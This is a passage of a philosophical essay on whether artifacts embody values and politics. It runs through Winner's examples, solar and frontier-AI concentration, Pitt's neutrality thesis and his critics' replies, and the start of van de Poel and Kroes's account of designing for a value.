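Winner complains that people who argue this way often leave unclear what they are asserting, and he separates the possibilities with two distinctions. A technology may *require* certain social conditions, or it may only be *strongly compatible* with them. And those conditions may be internal, meaning that they concern the people who operate the technology, or external, meaning that they concern the society around it. Together these give four forms:

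| | Internal conditions | External conditions |
|---|---|---|
| **Required** | An atom bomb needs a strict chain of command | Nuclear power needs an authoritarian state |
| **Strongly compatible** | Large industrial systems suit hierarchical management | Solar power suits a democratic society |

The claim about nuclear power comes from the environmentalist Denis Hayes, whom Winner quotes as saying that safe reliance on it may be possible only in a totalitarian state. Winner thinks the evidence on factories and railroads supports at least the claim about industrial systems.

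Winner uses "required" to mean practically necessary, not logically necessary. A ship whose crew votes on every turn of the wheel is logically possible, but he claims it wouldn't work as a ship. Practical necessity therefore depends on what counts as working, and Winner himself remarks that a ship parked at the dock needs only a caretaker.

One workable exception is enough to refute the claim that a technology requires a particular form of authority. The claim that a technology is compatible with a form of authority can be true despite exceptions, but it is informative only if it compares political systems, because most technologies are compatible with most systems to some degree.

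### Mills, ships and railroads

In *On Authority*, written in 1872, Friedrich Engels argued that large industry requires authority in its own operation. He was answering anarchists who wanted to abolish authority, and asked them to suppose a revolution had already given the factories to the workers. In a cotton mill, the cotton still has to pass through at least six operations, mostly in different rooms, and the machines all depend on steam. The workers have to agree on their hours and all keep to them. Questions about production and materials come up constantly, and someone has to settle them in a way that binds everybody. Railway workers have to keep to precise times to prevent accidents. On a ship in danger, everyone's life depends on instant obedience to one person.

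Engels claims less than Winner's summary suggests. In that summary, the mill workers must subordinate their wills to "the persons in charge of factory operations", which implies that a mill needs bosses. Engels defines authority as the imposition of another's will on ours, and he allows that a majority vote could settle questions in the mill and that a committee acting for the majority could run the railway. He counts both as authority because the outvoted worker has to go along. He insists on obedience to a single person only at sea, and only "in time of danger." His argument shows that people who run complicated machinery together need binding decisions, but it doesn't show who should make them, which is where democratic and authoritarian workplaces differ.

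Engels also distinguished the factory from the society around it. He expected the political state to disappear after the revolution, but he expected mills to keep fixed working hours. Plato had taken the opposite view in the *Republic*. By Winner's account, Plato thought that sailors must obey their captain and that governing a state is rather like commanding a ship. This comparison assumes that citizens, like a crew, have already agreed where they are going, but much of politics is about deciding that.

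Karl Marx seems to have disagreed with his collaborator Friedrich Engels about the source of despotism in the factory. Winner cites a passage in *Capital* where Marx argues that modern machinery does away with the old division of labor by technical means, but that capitalism then reproduces it in a worse form. On that view, the despotism comes from the factory's owners rather than its machinery.

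Winner's best historical evidence is *The Visible Hand*, a study of American business by the historian Alfred Chandler. Locomotives and track made fast travel possible in all weather, but moving goods and passengers safely and regularly over a large territory required managers to supervise each part of the line and executives to coordinate them. Chandler found that the small family firm, until then the usual form of business, mostly couldn't handle this. His finding is good evidence against running a railroad as a family firm, but much weaker evidence against a railroad governed by its workers, which he didn't examine.

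Winner himself cites car assembly teams in Sweden and worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia and elsewhere as counterexamples. He doesn't try to settle how well they worked. If these teams and plants made goods about as well as ordinary factories did, factories like theirs don't require control from the top. But they wouldn't refute Engels, because workers who choose their own managers still have to do what the managers tell them.

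Better evidence might not end the argument either. Suppose that a railroad under worker control ran its trains safely but a few minutes late. Whether hierarchy is "necessary" would then depend on how much punctuality people would give up for a say in their own work. Winner thinks that societies built on large technical systems seldom weigh this trade-off. When someone proposes that workers share in decisions, someone else answers, "Fine, but that's no way to run a railroad", and the proposal starts to look naive. The person who answers this way is presenting a judgment about priorities as a technical fact. I think this is the most useful point in the second half of Winner's essay, because it holds even if most claims of necessity turn out to be false.

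Winner also suspects that authority inside the factory affects politics outside it. He cites a study of American business leaders who were impatient with "one man, one vote" and asked how democracy could work for the nation if it didn't work for the firm. He admits that such findings are far from conclusive. Executives may like hierarchy because they are at the top of one, regardless of the technology their companies use.

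### The bomb and plutonium

Winner's clearest case is the atom bomb. He argues that because the bomb is so lethal, a centralized, rigidly hierarchical chain of command has to control it, and that this chain must be closed to any influence that might make it unpredictable. He thinks this is as true in a democracy as in a dictatorship, and that democracies have to keep the habits of nuclear command from spreading to the rest of the state.

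The bomb is a stronger case than the railroad because almost everyone shares the goal of preventing an accidental nuclear explosion, whereas people may accept a late train in exchange for workplace democracy. Still, Winner goes a little far when he says there is no other way. The bomb does seem to rule out a crew that decides for itself, but an elected assembly could write the rules the crew has to follow, and those rules could require several officials to agree before a launch.

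The bomb's physical properties help determine who must obey whom, which makes it political in Winner's sense. A defender of neutrality can accept that the bomb needs a strict chain of command and still say that the authority belongs to the officers and is necessary only because people want to avoid a disaster. But the same officers, with the same wish, wouldn't need such a chain of command to guard a warehouse full of blankets. This doesn't show that the bomb has a value in Pitt's sense, which would require it to endorse hierarchy.

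Winner's argument about plutonium concerns the wider society. Reactors produce plutonium as a byproduct, and when Winner wrote, some people proposed recycling it as fuel as uranium ran short. Widespread recycling would make theft more likely, including theft by terrorists. Winner drew on a legal study by Russell Ayres and expected governments to respond with background checks, wiretaps and informers, and perhaps with emergency measures under martial law, which could affect ordinary citizens as well as workers in the industry. Ayres thought that once someone had stolen plutonium, the case for "literally turning the country upside down" to recover it would be overwhelming.

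Here the necessity depends on how people reason. Winner concedes that nothing is required in an absolute sense, and a legislature could decide that some searches aren't worth the loss of liberty. But he argues that once a country has built the plants, officials will find it very hard to say so. This prediction is plausible, but it is weaker than the claim that nuclear power cannot exist without a police state.

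The argument also fits badly with his view that nuclear power is inflexible. He says its advocates are "dead wrong" to think they can fix its social effects by changing the design of reactors and waste systems. Yet his most detailed argument is about recycling plutonium, and a country could keep its reactors without doing that. It would still have to guard its spent fuel, but less plutonium would circulate as an ordinary commodity. So at least one choice about how to set up nuclear power seems to make a political difference.

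### What happened to solar power

The claim about solar power is easier to check, because people have now built a great deal of it. Advocates in the 1970s argued that building many small, scattered solar systems made far more sense than building a few central plants. They also thought local communities could understand and control such systems, which would help those communities manage their own affairs. Winner was doubtful, and expected the results to depend on how people arranged both the hardware and the institutions around it.

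The advocates were wrong about central plants. The world added 698 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity in 2025, 59 percent of it in large, centralized installations, according to *Snapshot of Global PV Markets* (2026), from the International Energy Agency's research program on solar panels (IEA-PVPS). REN21's *Renewables 2025 Global Status Report* (2025) lists 382 GW of new utility-scale solar in 2024 and 200 GW of rooftop and other distributed systems, with the utility-scale part growing almost twice as fast.

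But a substantial part of new solar capacity is distributed. IEA-PVPS puts it at more than 280 GW of the 2025 additions, and reports that Pakistan's growth of nearly 16 GW was almost entirely distributed. REN21 attributes the Pakistani boom to cheap panels and high electricity prices, so people there didn't need a political reason to generate their own power. In Germany, Clean Energy Wire's *Germany’s renewable electricity generation capacity rises 11%, driven by solar* reports a roughly even split in 2025 between systems on buildings and systems on open ground. The trend there favors large sites, however. pv magazine's *Germany adds 17.5 GW of solar in 2025* (2026) reports that new solar parks grew by about 25 percent while small rooftop systems fell by about as much. Germans also added roughly 0.5 GW of plug-in panels on their balconies, a scale at which nuclear reactors can't be built.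 The comparative claim, that solar power is easier to decentralize than nuclear power, therefore holds up well.

The connection to democracy is less clear. An analyst at the energy research group Ember told PV Tech that in some Chinese provinces more than half of solar capacity is distributed, so small-scale solar can also spread under one-party rule. China now requires these systems to be "monitorable, measurable, adjustable and controllable", as IEA-PVPS puts it. This helps grid operators balance supply and demand, but a household that generates its own electricity under such a rule has less independence than the advocates hoped for.

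These figures also describe the size and location of solar installations, not who owns them. One company can own the panels on thousands of roofs, and the residents of a village can own a solar park together.

Owning solar panels doesn't guarantee control over them either. The panels need an inverter, a device that converts their current into the form the grid uses, and manufacturers can often update modern inverters over the internet. The European manufacturers' association ESMC, citing a report by the consultancy DNV, says that Huawei and Sungrow have remote access to 168 GW of European solar capacity. ESMC's members compete with Chinese firms, so it has an interest in raising the alarm. The German broadcaster DW quotes an estimate that control of about 10 GW would be enough to cause major disruption to Europe's grid, though it knows of no case in which anyone has used Chinese inverters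 to shut part of the grid down. Winner's doubt was well founded, because panels can be spread across a million roofs while two companies are still able to switch many of them off.

### Does frontier AI require concentrated control?

People now make similar arguments about frontier AI models, the most capable models at a given time. To train these models, developers use large numbers of computer chips to adjust the weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. The internal form of the question is whether this training requires control by a few organizations or only makes it likely.

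The best argument that AI requires a particular form of authority is the scale of its equipment. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the industry, estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that in November 2026 the largest site, at New Carlisle, could supply its computing hardware with about 1,037 megawatts. San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI says that such sites cost tens of billions of dollars and that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Google, SpaceXAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta own all the sites that had held the record by May 2026. A university or a cooperative could hardly afford to build one.

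The best case against a requirement comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of these had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its index of general capability. It also estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot trained the open-weight Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Kimi K2.5 scored about the same as xAI's Grok 4, which came out six months earlier and used perhaps 86 times as much computing. The figure for Grok 4 is speculative, and Grok 4 may have been unusually wasteful. But Epoch AI's similarly speculative estimate for GPT-5, which scored slightly higher than both, is also more than ten times the figure for Kimi K2.5.

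Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that newer open models can do many of the coding tasks that lifted Anthropic's annual recurring revenue above $65 billion. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found earlier that models small enough to run on consumer hardware match frontier models within a year or less.

Both cases have weaknesses. A large data center can run many jobs at once, so its size doesn't show how much computing any one model needs. In the opposing case, the four-month gap is an average over many tasks, and Epoch AI puts the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the general gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Open-weight developers may also depend on the leaders, for example by training on the output of closed models. If so, their low costs don't show that they could reach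 the frontier alone. Publishing a model's weights lets many people use and modify it, but the company that trained it still made the decisions about its training.

Much of the disagreement comes from differing goals. Building the most capable model probably does require an enormous concentration of chips and money, because rivals keep raising the standard, but matching last year's best requires far less. People who say "we have to be first" are therefore treating a choice of goal as a technical requirement, much as people do when they say "that's no way to run a railroad".

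Even at the frontier, the concentration of equipment doesn't determine who should control it. Amazon owns the New Carlisle site and Anthropic uses it, while Oracle owns OpenAI's site at Abilene, so different organizations already own the machines and make the decisions about training. A public laboratory or a group of governments could in principle fill either role. A training run needs binding decisions about data and design, much as Engels's mill needed fixed hours, but a committee could make them. Training at the frontier thus seems to require concentrated resources but only to favor concentrated private control.

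Plutonium is the nearest parallel for AI's effects on the wider society. In an October 2026 report, Epoch AI describes using the open-weight model GLM 5.3 to attack the Firefox browser. The model turned security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Officials could cite results like this to justify monitoring the people who run such models, or allowing only a few approved companies to have them. Searching the country would be even less useful than in Ayres's case, because nobody can recover every copy of a file, so officials would probably face pressure to prevent publication. But these attacks depended on the delay between publishing a fix and shipping it. Developers could shorten that delay without monitoring anyone, so the attacks don't yet show that society needs to monitor users or restrict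 who can have the models.

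## Pitt's case that values belong only to people

Pitt can accept that high steps keep wheelchair users off a bus, that the tomato harvester favored large farms, and that an atom bomb needs a strict chain of command. He denies that the bus, the harvester or the bomb therefore has a value, or contains one that somebody put there. He starts from a definition of value, then raises four objections to anyone who claims to have found a value in an artifact.

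### Values as motives

Pitt defines a value as "an endorsement of a preferred state of affairs" by a person or group, and it motivates them to act. Suppose a woman wants the river in her town to be clean and goes to council meetings because of it. Her endorsement is a value in Pitt's sense. If she only thought a clean river would be nice and never acted on it, it wouldn't count, because Pitt says that endorsing a goal means acting to bring it about. In a note, he adds that he uses "values" and "intentions" somewhat interchangeably, since both motivate people.

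Bridges don't endorse anything, so the definition seems to settle the question at once. Pitt acknowledged that he would "win by default" if he merely asserted that artifacts can't have values, and that he owed his readers an argument. He argued that either artifacts have no values, or they have them only because people with values made them. In the second case, calling an artifact value-laden doesn't distinguish it from any other artifact, because people with values make everything that people make.

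Miller thinks the definition still begs the question. Costa and Andrade (2024), in *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts*, agree, and add that Pitt fails by his own standard, because a motive is a mental state and roads have no mental states. This criticism is fair when applied to *having* values. But Pitt also denies that artifacts have values embedded in them, and Costa and Andrade point out that embodying a value is different from having one. An angry letter expresses its writer's anger although the paper isn't angry. Pitt's definition alone doesn't rule out a bridge carrying someone's endorsement in a similar way, so he still needs his other objections.

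Costa and Andrade also argue that the definition is circular, because people who prefer one state of affairs to another must already value the first more highly. This objection seems weaker, since someone can prefer tea to coffee without first judging that tea is more valuable. Pitt, who follows Hume, would say that the preference comes first.

Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, finds a more serious fault in Pitt's argument. Heyndels argues that a value is what people endorse, not their endorsement of it. Fairness is a value, and a judge's support for fairness is an attitude toward that value. If Heyndels is right, a bus with high steps can go against fairness even if nobody endorsed keeping disabled people at home. Pitt might answer that fairness is just people's support for it, but he would still have to distinguish that support from what people are supporting.

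Miller defines a value differently, as any basis for distinguishing situations and ranking them by how much people care about them or by how things ought to be. He argues that values don't have to motivate anyone. For example, he can value the beauty of mathematics without wanting to do any, and excellence in archery without wanting to shoot or watch. Heyndels suggests that Pitt could distinguish values that move people to act from values they only appreciate.

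Miller's definition usefully leaves open whether a material object could hold a value, but it doesn't show that any object does. A nine-foot overpass separates tall vehicles from short ones, but it doesn't rank anything. The ranking comes from someone who thinks bus passengers shouldn't reach the beach. An AI system that chooses its own actions, by contrast, might rank things itself.

### Where is the value?

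Pitt asks his opponents to imagine a drawing of one of Moses's overpasses and to point to the value in it. They might point to the arrow that marks the clearance, but the arrow only gives a number, and the drawing contains many others, including the depth of the roadbed. Pitt wants a principled reason to call the height a human value and the depth just a depth. He can't find values in the finished overpass either. He sees bricks, stones and pavement, and asks whether the values have colors and how much they weigh.

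Pitt also considers a way around this objection, based on G. E. Moore's view that goodness is a simple property, which nobody can reduce to natural properties such as pleasure. Someone could say that an overpass is bad in this way. According to Costa and Andrade, Pitt replies that if nobody can say where the badness is, talk of it is only metaphorical. The badness would also be a value of the overpass and not of Moses, so there would have to be technological values apart from human ones, and someone would have to explain what those are. This is a reasonable reply to Moore's followers, but neither Winner nor Miller relies on Moore.

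Miller reconstructs the objection as an argument with two premises, both of which he rejects. The first is that an artifact embodies a value, in any interesting sense, only if people can identify the value empirically from the artifact. The second is that people can't identify values this way.

Miller objects to the requirement that people be able to identify the value, saying that Pitt confuses whether a value is present with whether anyone can detect it. He imagines a blind woman who admires great archers and collects their memorabilia but can't recognize a good archer. The archer's excellence is there even though she can't identify it. He also mentions city benches with high bars between the seats, which keep homeless people from lying down. The bars work well partly because most people don't notice what they are for.

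Heyndels answers both examples convincingly. The blind woman might recognize a good archer by how the archer talks or how steadily the archer draws the bow. Even if she couldn't, other people could. Most people can't tell from Twitter's source code whether it boosts its owner's posts, but a programmer can, which makes the fact identifiable. Similarly, most people may overlook the bench's purpose while a few work it out. Miller would need an example of a value in an artifact that nobody could ever identify, and it is hard to see how he could know of one.

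So the dispute depends on whether people can identify values in artifacts. Miller says they sometimes can, by reading what is written about an artifact or on it. The design documents for a computer game environment that teaches girls to program list autonomy and gender equity as guiding values, and some products carry slogans such as "environmentally friendly." He calls such documents evidence of the values, not the place where the values are. But they are weak evidence, since a manufacturer can print "environmentally friendly" on a gasoline-powered leaf blower. Design documents are more trustworthy, but they show what the designers wanted, which is consistent with Pitt's view that values belong to people.

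Miller's example of a road sign marked "danger" is better. Miller argues that the sign's message can't be neatly separated from its metal, because drivers have to be able to see and read the sign in their headlights. A flashing sign that distracted them from the danger wouldn't embody safety. This is Miller's reply to the objection that the value of safety lies in the message and the metal is neutral. Heyndels thinks Pitt could agree with all this. A message about safety may need a certain kind of material, but it doesn't follow that the material has a value of its own.

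Heyndels's stronger reply is that Pitt treats artifacts as if they were only physical objects. Artifacts also have functions, and nobody can find a function in a drawing in the way Pitt demands. A car's brakes are for slowing it down, but this function has no color or weight. Yet engineers describe artifacts by their functions all the time, and a mechanic can tell good brakes from bad ones. If Pitt's questions showed that overpasses contain no values, similar questions would show that brakes have no function.

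Pitt could accept this and say that functions come from people too, since people want cars to slow down. But then values might be in artifacts as much as functions are, which would satisfy many of his opponents.

Still, a function isn't a value. A mechanic can find out what the brakes are for without deciding whether it is good for cars to slow down. Heyndels tries to get from function to value through intentions, because people can approve or disapprove of what a designer meant an artifact to do. Pitt would answer that they are then approving or disapproving of the designer. So Pitt's objection doesn't show that an artifact is nothing more than bricks and stones, but his opponents have to do more than find a function to show that it carries values.

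### Miller's test

Miller offers a test for when an artifact embodies a value. It does so if three things are true:

1. The artifact has a value-laden function.
2. It needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively.
3. There is no other reasonable justification for those features.

This gives Pitt the principled distinction he asked for. Ordinary engineering justifies the depth of a roadbed, because it must be a certain depth to support traffic, whoever is driving. The height of the overpass is different if its only justification is that it keeps out people who ride buses.

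The test works best on an example that Miller takes from the philosopher Eric Katz, the furnaces in Nazi death camps. Unlike ordinary cremation furnaces, they had extra chambers to burn bodies faster. They had no ornament, and they didn't keep the ashes of different people apart, because the Nazis didn't intend to return the ashes to families. It is hard to think of a decent purpose that would justify this combination of features.

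But the test doesn't settle the case of the overpasses, Miller's main example. Low bridges cost less than high ones, and the parkways were closed to buses and trucks anyway, so there was another reasonable justification for making the bridges low. Miller assumes for the sake of argument that the story about Moses is true, but that doesn't remove the other justification, because Moses could have had both a racist motive and a good engineering reason. The bars on benches raise a similar problem, since a city could say that they help elderly people stand up.

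Miller says in a note that his test is only a sufficient condition, so an artifact that doesn't pass may still embody a value. This protects the test from counterexamples, but the test then can't settle many of the cases people argue about.

Whether the test requires knowing the designers' reasons depends on what "justification" means. If it means the reasons the designers actually had, an investigator has to read their letters or interview their colleagues, and Pitt could then say that the investigator found the value in the designers and not in the artifact. If it means any reason a sensible person could give for the features, the designers' thoughts don't matter. An archaeologist who digs up iron shackles the size of human ankles can tell from what she knows about ankles and iron that they were for restraining people, even if she has no idea who made them.

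Miller's wording fits this second meaning better, and it makes the test more useful against Pitt. In practice, though, Miller often looks for the designers' reasons. He borrows van de Poel and Kroes's principle that people have reasons to respond favorably to anything valuable, and infers that people can identify values by asking what reasons lie behind a design. But that inference needs the converse principle, that anything people have reasons to respond favorably to is valuable, and Miller admits that this is false. So asking for reasons may help someone guess which values are involved, but it can't prove that the artifact has them.

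Miller also anticipates the objection that this reasoning isn't observation. He replies that scientific observation involves reasoning too. Without a theory, J. J. Thomson's discovery of the electron would be little more than a report that drops of water behaved oddly near charged plates. This is a good answer to anyone who expects to see values the way people see colors. But the theories Miller has in mind for artifacts are moral. Two people can agree that the bars on a bench stop anyone from sleeping there and still disagree about whether that is cruel, and examining the bench more closely won't settle it.

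Pitt's best objection is to the first condition, which already assumes that a function can be value-laden. The archaeologist can discover that the shackles were for restraining people, but to say that restraining them was *bad*, she must either know whether the shackles held slaves or murderers or think that shackling anyone is wrong. Someone who already thinks that a function is evil can use Miller's test to trace the evil to particular features of the artifact. The test gives no reason to reject Pitt's view that only the people who wanted the function were evil.

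### Whose value is it?

Pitt thinks that even if an artifact did contain a value, it would be hard to say whose value it was. His example is the football stadium at Virginia Tech, his own university. The president may see it as a source of prestige, a player as a step toward a professional career, and many students as a symbol of everything good about the university. As Costa and Andrade report, Pitt adds that some people may think a football stadium conflicts with what a university is for. He sees no good reason to say that the stadium embodies one of these values and not the others.

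Miller answers by comparing flags to five-dollar bills, drawing on the philosopher John Searle's account of social facts. Once enough people share the relevant beliefs, one person's odd view doesn't change what the flag stands for.

The comparison works for flags because people broadly agree about them. Pitt's point is that people disagree about the stadium, so the comparison doesn't work there, and Miller concedes that the stadium is less clear-cut.

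Miller also argues that the stadium's physical features limit what people can sensibly take it to mean. If Virginia Tech hadn't cared about football, it would have built something much smaller, and a dozen dingy bleachers could hardly stand for prestige. This is true, but it only shows that the *university* values football, just as a man's credit card bill can show what he cares about without having values itself.

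Costa and Andrade have a better answer. They separate an artifact's function from its makers' motives and from the uses other people find for it. A chair is for sitting on, even if one person made it for the money and another throws it in a fight. Likewise, a stadium is for letting a large crowd watch a game, whatever the president hoped to gain from it. So the question "whose value?" need not have a different answer for each person with an opinion.

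But letting a crowd watch a game is not obviously good or bad. Pitt may well be right that this stadium embodies no moral value. His opponents can concede this, since they need only one artifact that does embody one.

### What if the effects change?

Pitt's third objection is that an artifact can end up working against the value it supposedly embodies. Even if Moses built his overpasses low to keep Black bus passengers away from the beach, a bus company might have seen a chance to sell lower, cheaper buses, and the passengers would have reached the beach after all. Pitt similarly argues that if the university gained its prestige by building up the football team at the expense of teaching and research, it isn't clear that the stadium embodies a good value.

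Miller thinks this objection could mean two things. The first is that consequences are poor evidence of an artifact's values, because people often fail to foresee them. Miller agrees that consequences are fallible evidence, but says this makes values difficult but not impossible to identify. The second is that if the overpasses had helped Black passengers, they would never have embodied racism. Miller doesn't decide whether that is right, but says that in many other cases designers predict the consequences correctly, and the consequences fit the value.

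This reply is good enough against a claim about all artifacts, but the objection is still a good reason to say which circumstances we have in mind when we call an artifact good or bad. A lock that every burglar can open is still for keeping burglars out, because an artifact can fail at its function without losing it. But if the low buses had carried passengers to the beach for eighty years, it would be strange to keep calling the overpasses exclusionary without saying when and for whom. Heyndels accepts that the value an artifact embodies may change if most of its later uses differ from what its designer intended.

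Pitt's story is somewhat plausible, since buses may have become lower after the early years, as Haigh guessed. But the parkway ban would still have applied to lower buses, so Pitt's bus company would also have needed a legal way around it.

Miller thinks that unintended consequences can also reveal values. In a widely watched 2009 video, an HP face-tracking camera followed a white woman's face but not a Black man's. Early color film captured light skin well and dark skin badly, and technicians calibrated their prints with a photograph of a white woman. Miller suggests that the makers of these products tacitly judged some customers' needs to be less important. They may have, but careless testing could have produced the same camera. Even if they did make that judgment, Pitt can say that the value belonged to them rather than to the products.

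According to Costa and Andrade, Pitt similarly argues that bias in face recognition software comes from the programmers, who gave it biased instructions and data. Costa and Andrade think there can be something morally wrong with the software even if there is nothing wrong with its creators. Bias that came from the programmers can still be in the software, just as a printer's misprint remains in a book after it is sold. Pitt could agree and still deny that the bias is a value in his sense, since software that fails on dark faces doesn't endorse failing on them.

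### Are there too many values to pick one?

Pitt's last objection, on which he spends the most effort, concerns the number of values that go into an artifact. He borrows an argument from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, that scientists have to make ethical judgments in order to do science. Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People need to be very sure that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison, but they can be less sure that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

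Some philosophers had replied that a scientist can just report how probable a hypothesis is and let others accept or reject it. Rudner answered that the report is itself a hypothesis, which the scientist has to accept on incomplete evidence.

Pitt applies this to engineering. Miller illustrates the point with two methods of casting a concrete ceiling, an established one and a much cheaper new one. Engineers who care a great deal about safety will demand more evidence before accepting that the new method is safe than engineers who care mostly about cost. Pitt concludes that any artifact results from so many of these value-laden decisions that nobody can single out *the* value it embodies, except arbitrarily.

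He adds that users bring their own values. The F-16 fighter jet is a weapon, but Costa and Andrade report that, according to Pitt, people can also value it as a technical marvel or for its speed and maneuverability. A person can find the plane beautiful and hate its purpose.

Pitt is right that decisions about technology involve many values, but Rudner's argument doesn't show that these values end up in the product. If a strict inspector and a careless one approve identical belt buckles, nobody could find the difference in their values by examining the buckles. Engineers with different values, however, might build different ceilings. This suggests shortening Pitt's list by ignoring any value whose absence would have left the artifact unchanged.

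The list may still be long, because cost, safety, appearance and the deadline can all affect a ceiling. Asking again about the artifact's function, as Costa and Andrade recommend, helps here. The F-16's speed and maneuverability make it a better fighter, while its beauty is, for most purposes, a bonus, so it isn't arbitrary to say that the plane is primarily a weapon. Pitt's worry is more serious for something like a smartphone, which has dozens of functions that serve different and sometimes conflicting ends. Anyone who says that *the* value of a smartphone is freedom, or distraction, is probably choosing arbitrarily.

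Pitt also thinks that if all decisions involve values, it is trivial to say that a particular artifact is value-laden. Saying only that is trivial, but we can learn more from hearing which values were involved. All food contains calories, so it isn't very informative to say that a doughnut does, but many people would like to know how many it contains. It can likewise be informative to learn that a builder saved money by accepting a one-in-a-hundred chance that the ceiling would fall.

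Rudner's conclusion was nearly the opposite of Pitt's. He thought that because value judgments were everywhere, they needed closer examination. He rejected weaker arguments for values in science, such as the argument that scientists choose which problems to study or that they have human feelings. But he thought he had found value judgments inside the method itself, and he concluded that scientists should state them openly. If they made these judgments unconsciously or haphazardly, he wrote, an essential part of their method would be "scientifically out of control."

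### Does durability make a difference?

Miller answers the charge of triviality differently. He thinks values in artifacts are special because artifacts last. When Moses built his overpasses, racial segregation was widespread in the United States. American society has since moved a long way from it, but the overpasses are still there, and Miller says their material makes Moses's values "impervious" to political change.

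He considers the objection that people can rebuild things, and that customs are often hard to change too. He replies that rebuilding has its own difficulties. Many New York subway stations have stairs, few elevators and narrow platforms. The original builders could have made the system accessible to disabled people, but the city would now have to dig up much of it and move water mains and electrical lines to do so.

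Old software is another example, because the people who wrote it leave and nobody remaining knows exactly how it works. In 2016, the United States still controlled its nuclear weapons with 1970s computers that used eight-inch floppy disks. In 2015, a single Commodore Amiga from the 1980s still ran the heating and air conditioning for nineteen public schools in Grand Rapids, Michigan. The man who had programmed it in high school still came back occasionally to fix it, because a replacement would have cost at least $1.5 million.

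These examples show that artifacts can be very hard to replace, which is a good reason to think carefully before building them, but they don't show that the artifacts contain values. The Amiga has lasted for the same reasons as many of Miller's other examples, and nobody thinks it embodies a moral outlook. Durability can preserve a value only if the artifact already contains it, so durability can't show that the value is there.

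Durability isn't unique to artifacts either. The rule against commercial vehicles on the Long Island parkways was still in force in 2017, so it had lasted about as long as the overpasses. A value also doesn't need to last long to be worth mentioning. Some syringes lock after one injection so that nobody can reuse them and spread an infection. Such a syringe may be in use for less than a minute, but it is still informative to say that its designers built it for safety.

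Miller's point about old software also creates a problem for his test. He quotes the programmer Joel Spolsky, who says that old code often looks like a mess because it is full of small fixes for bugs that everyone has forgotten. A new programmer may see no reason for a fix and delete it, and then the bug comes back. Miller's test depends on whether there is any other reasonable justification for a feature, and the older an artifact is, the more likely it is that a good justification once existed but has been forgotten.

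Miller gives a good practical reason to care about designs, but durability alone doesn't answer the charge of triviality. The better answer is that designs differ, and which one people get can matter a great deal.

### The wrong road and the conspiracy

Pitt discusses Winner's overpasses several times but puts them on the Long Island Expressway instead of the parkways Winner wrote about. The mistake doesn't affect the question about the blueprint, which Pitt could ask about any overpass. It matters more for the history, because the rule that kept buses out applied to parkways. Pitt shows little interest in that history and only mentions in a note that it is disputed.

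Pitt is less fair to Winner when he turns to motives. He suspects that some people attribute values to artifacts so they can blame the artifacts for what people do. He thinks others have an ideology and hold things like money or nuclear power plants responsible for what is wrong with the world. As Costa and Andrade describe his complaint, no evidence can change these people's minds, because they explain any evidence against their view as the work of hidden powers. Pitt calls this "little more than conspiracy theory run amok."

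Pitt's complaint has some merit, since many people have repeated the story about Moses without checking it, and some versions have become more sinister with each retelling. But Winner saw no plot behind the tomato harvester or, for the most part, behind the buses and buildings that shut out disabled people. Pitt's complaint doesn't apply to these examples, which Winner most needs if the story about Moses is false.

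Evidence could also count against these claims. If small growers had done as well as large ones after the harvester arrived, Winner would have been wrong about its effects. Even if everyone who disagreed with Pitt had a bad motive, they could still be right about artifacts.

### Which thesis Pitt defends

Toward the end of his chapter, Pitt distinguishes three versions of the neutrality thesis:

1. Artifacts don't have values embedded in them.
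2. Even if artifacts do embody human values, they embody so many that it means nothing significant to say so.
3. Nobody knows whether artifacts embody values, because nobody knows what values look like.

Pitt's definition of value supports the flat denial, and his questions about the blueprint mostly support the claim of ignorance. But he says he has "more seriously been elaborating a defense" of the claim that there are too many values, and Costa and Andrade take that claim to be his considered position.

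This is surprising, because the claim that there are too many values is compatible with artifacts being full of them. That claim doesn't support a gun dealer who says his guns contain no values. At most, it supports telling the dealer's critics that they have picked out one value among many.

It also means that Pitt and some of his critics are arguing about different things. Heyndels attacks the strong claim that artifacts *cannot* embody moral values, and acknowledges that this leaves out the part of Pitt's argument about triviality. Someone could agree with Heyndels that an artifact can embody a moral value and still think, with Pitt, that nobody can say which one without choosing arbitrarily. To answer Pitt on this point, his opponents need a general account of which of the many values behind an artifact count as the artifact's own.

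## Two accounts of how a value gets into a design

Pitt thinks that so many values go into an artifact that nobody can single out the ones it embodies. Philosophers have proposed two ways to identify these values. Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes look at what the designers were trying to achieve, while Michael Klenk looks at what the artifact makes people more likely to do.

Van de Poel and Kroes had a practical reason for taking up the question. Some engineers follow an approach called Value Sensitive Design, which aims to build moral values into products systematically. This approach depends on artifacts being able to embody such values. In their chapter of the volume edited by Kroes and Verbeek, van de Poel and Kroes argue that they can.

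### Designing for a value

Van de Poel and Kroes start from the principle that people have reasons to respond favorably to anything valuable, so a thing that gives nobody such a reason has no value. But having a reason to protect something doesn't show that it is valuable. Suppose a woman promises to give a friend an old lamp tomorrow. The promise gives her a reason to keep the lamp safe tonight, even if the lamp is worthless. Philosophers call this the wrong kind of reason. To show that an artifact embodies a value, van de Poel and Kroes need reasons that come from the artifact itself.

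It isn't obvious what "the artifact itself" includes, since an artifact has a function only in relation to people. Van de Poel and Kroes adapt the philosopher Jonathan Dancy's distinction between features that generate a value and features that only help or hinder the generating ones. They put whatever the designers deliberately gave the artifact in the first group and the circumstances of a particular use in the second. For example, engineers design speed bumps for traffic safety, and this gives drivers a reason to slow down beyond those they already had. On a racetrack, the right response to the same bump might be to take it fast and skillfully. The setting affects whether the bump makes anyone safer, but it doesn't change what the engineers designed the bump for.

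On their account, an artifact embodies a value if two things are true:

1. Its designers designed it for that value.
2. Its designed properties can achieve that value, or contribute to it, in appropriate circumstances.

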